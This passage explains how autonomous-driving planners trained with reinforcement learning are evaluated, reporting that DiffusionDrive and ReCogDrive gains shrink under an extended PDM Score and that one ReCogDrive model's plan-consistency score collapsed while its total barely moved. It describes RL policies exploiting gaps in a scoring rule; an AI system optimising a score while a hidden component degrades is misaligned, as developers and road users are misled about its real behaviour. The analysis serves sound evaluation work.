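If a specification misses a property, evaluators can add it and rescore existing rollouts, provided the recordings contain the necessary information. Zhu and colleagues did this by applying the extended PDM Score to plans they had already collected. The second version of DiffusionDrive, which was trained with reinforcement learning, led the first by 0.029 on the original score but by only 0.003 on the extended one, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller ReCogDrive model kept 0.019 of its original 0.042 gain.

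Adding the missing rule to the training target may also help. TOAD, a method that searches for plans with high predicted scores, slightly reduced compliance with driving direction when it used the original score and slightly increased it when the score included direction. The two versions of TOAD also differed in other ways, so the added rule may not be the only reason.

A score that combines more rules can still hide a serious decline in one of them. After reinforcement learning, the larger ReCogDrive model's score for agreement between successive plans fell from 0.769 to 0.204 in the first stage of NAVSIM's extended test. Because other components improved, its total score changed by only 0.008, within the margin of error. Developers who train on a score therefore need to check each component afterwards, including those already in the total.
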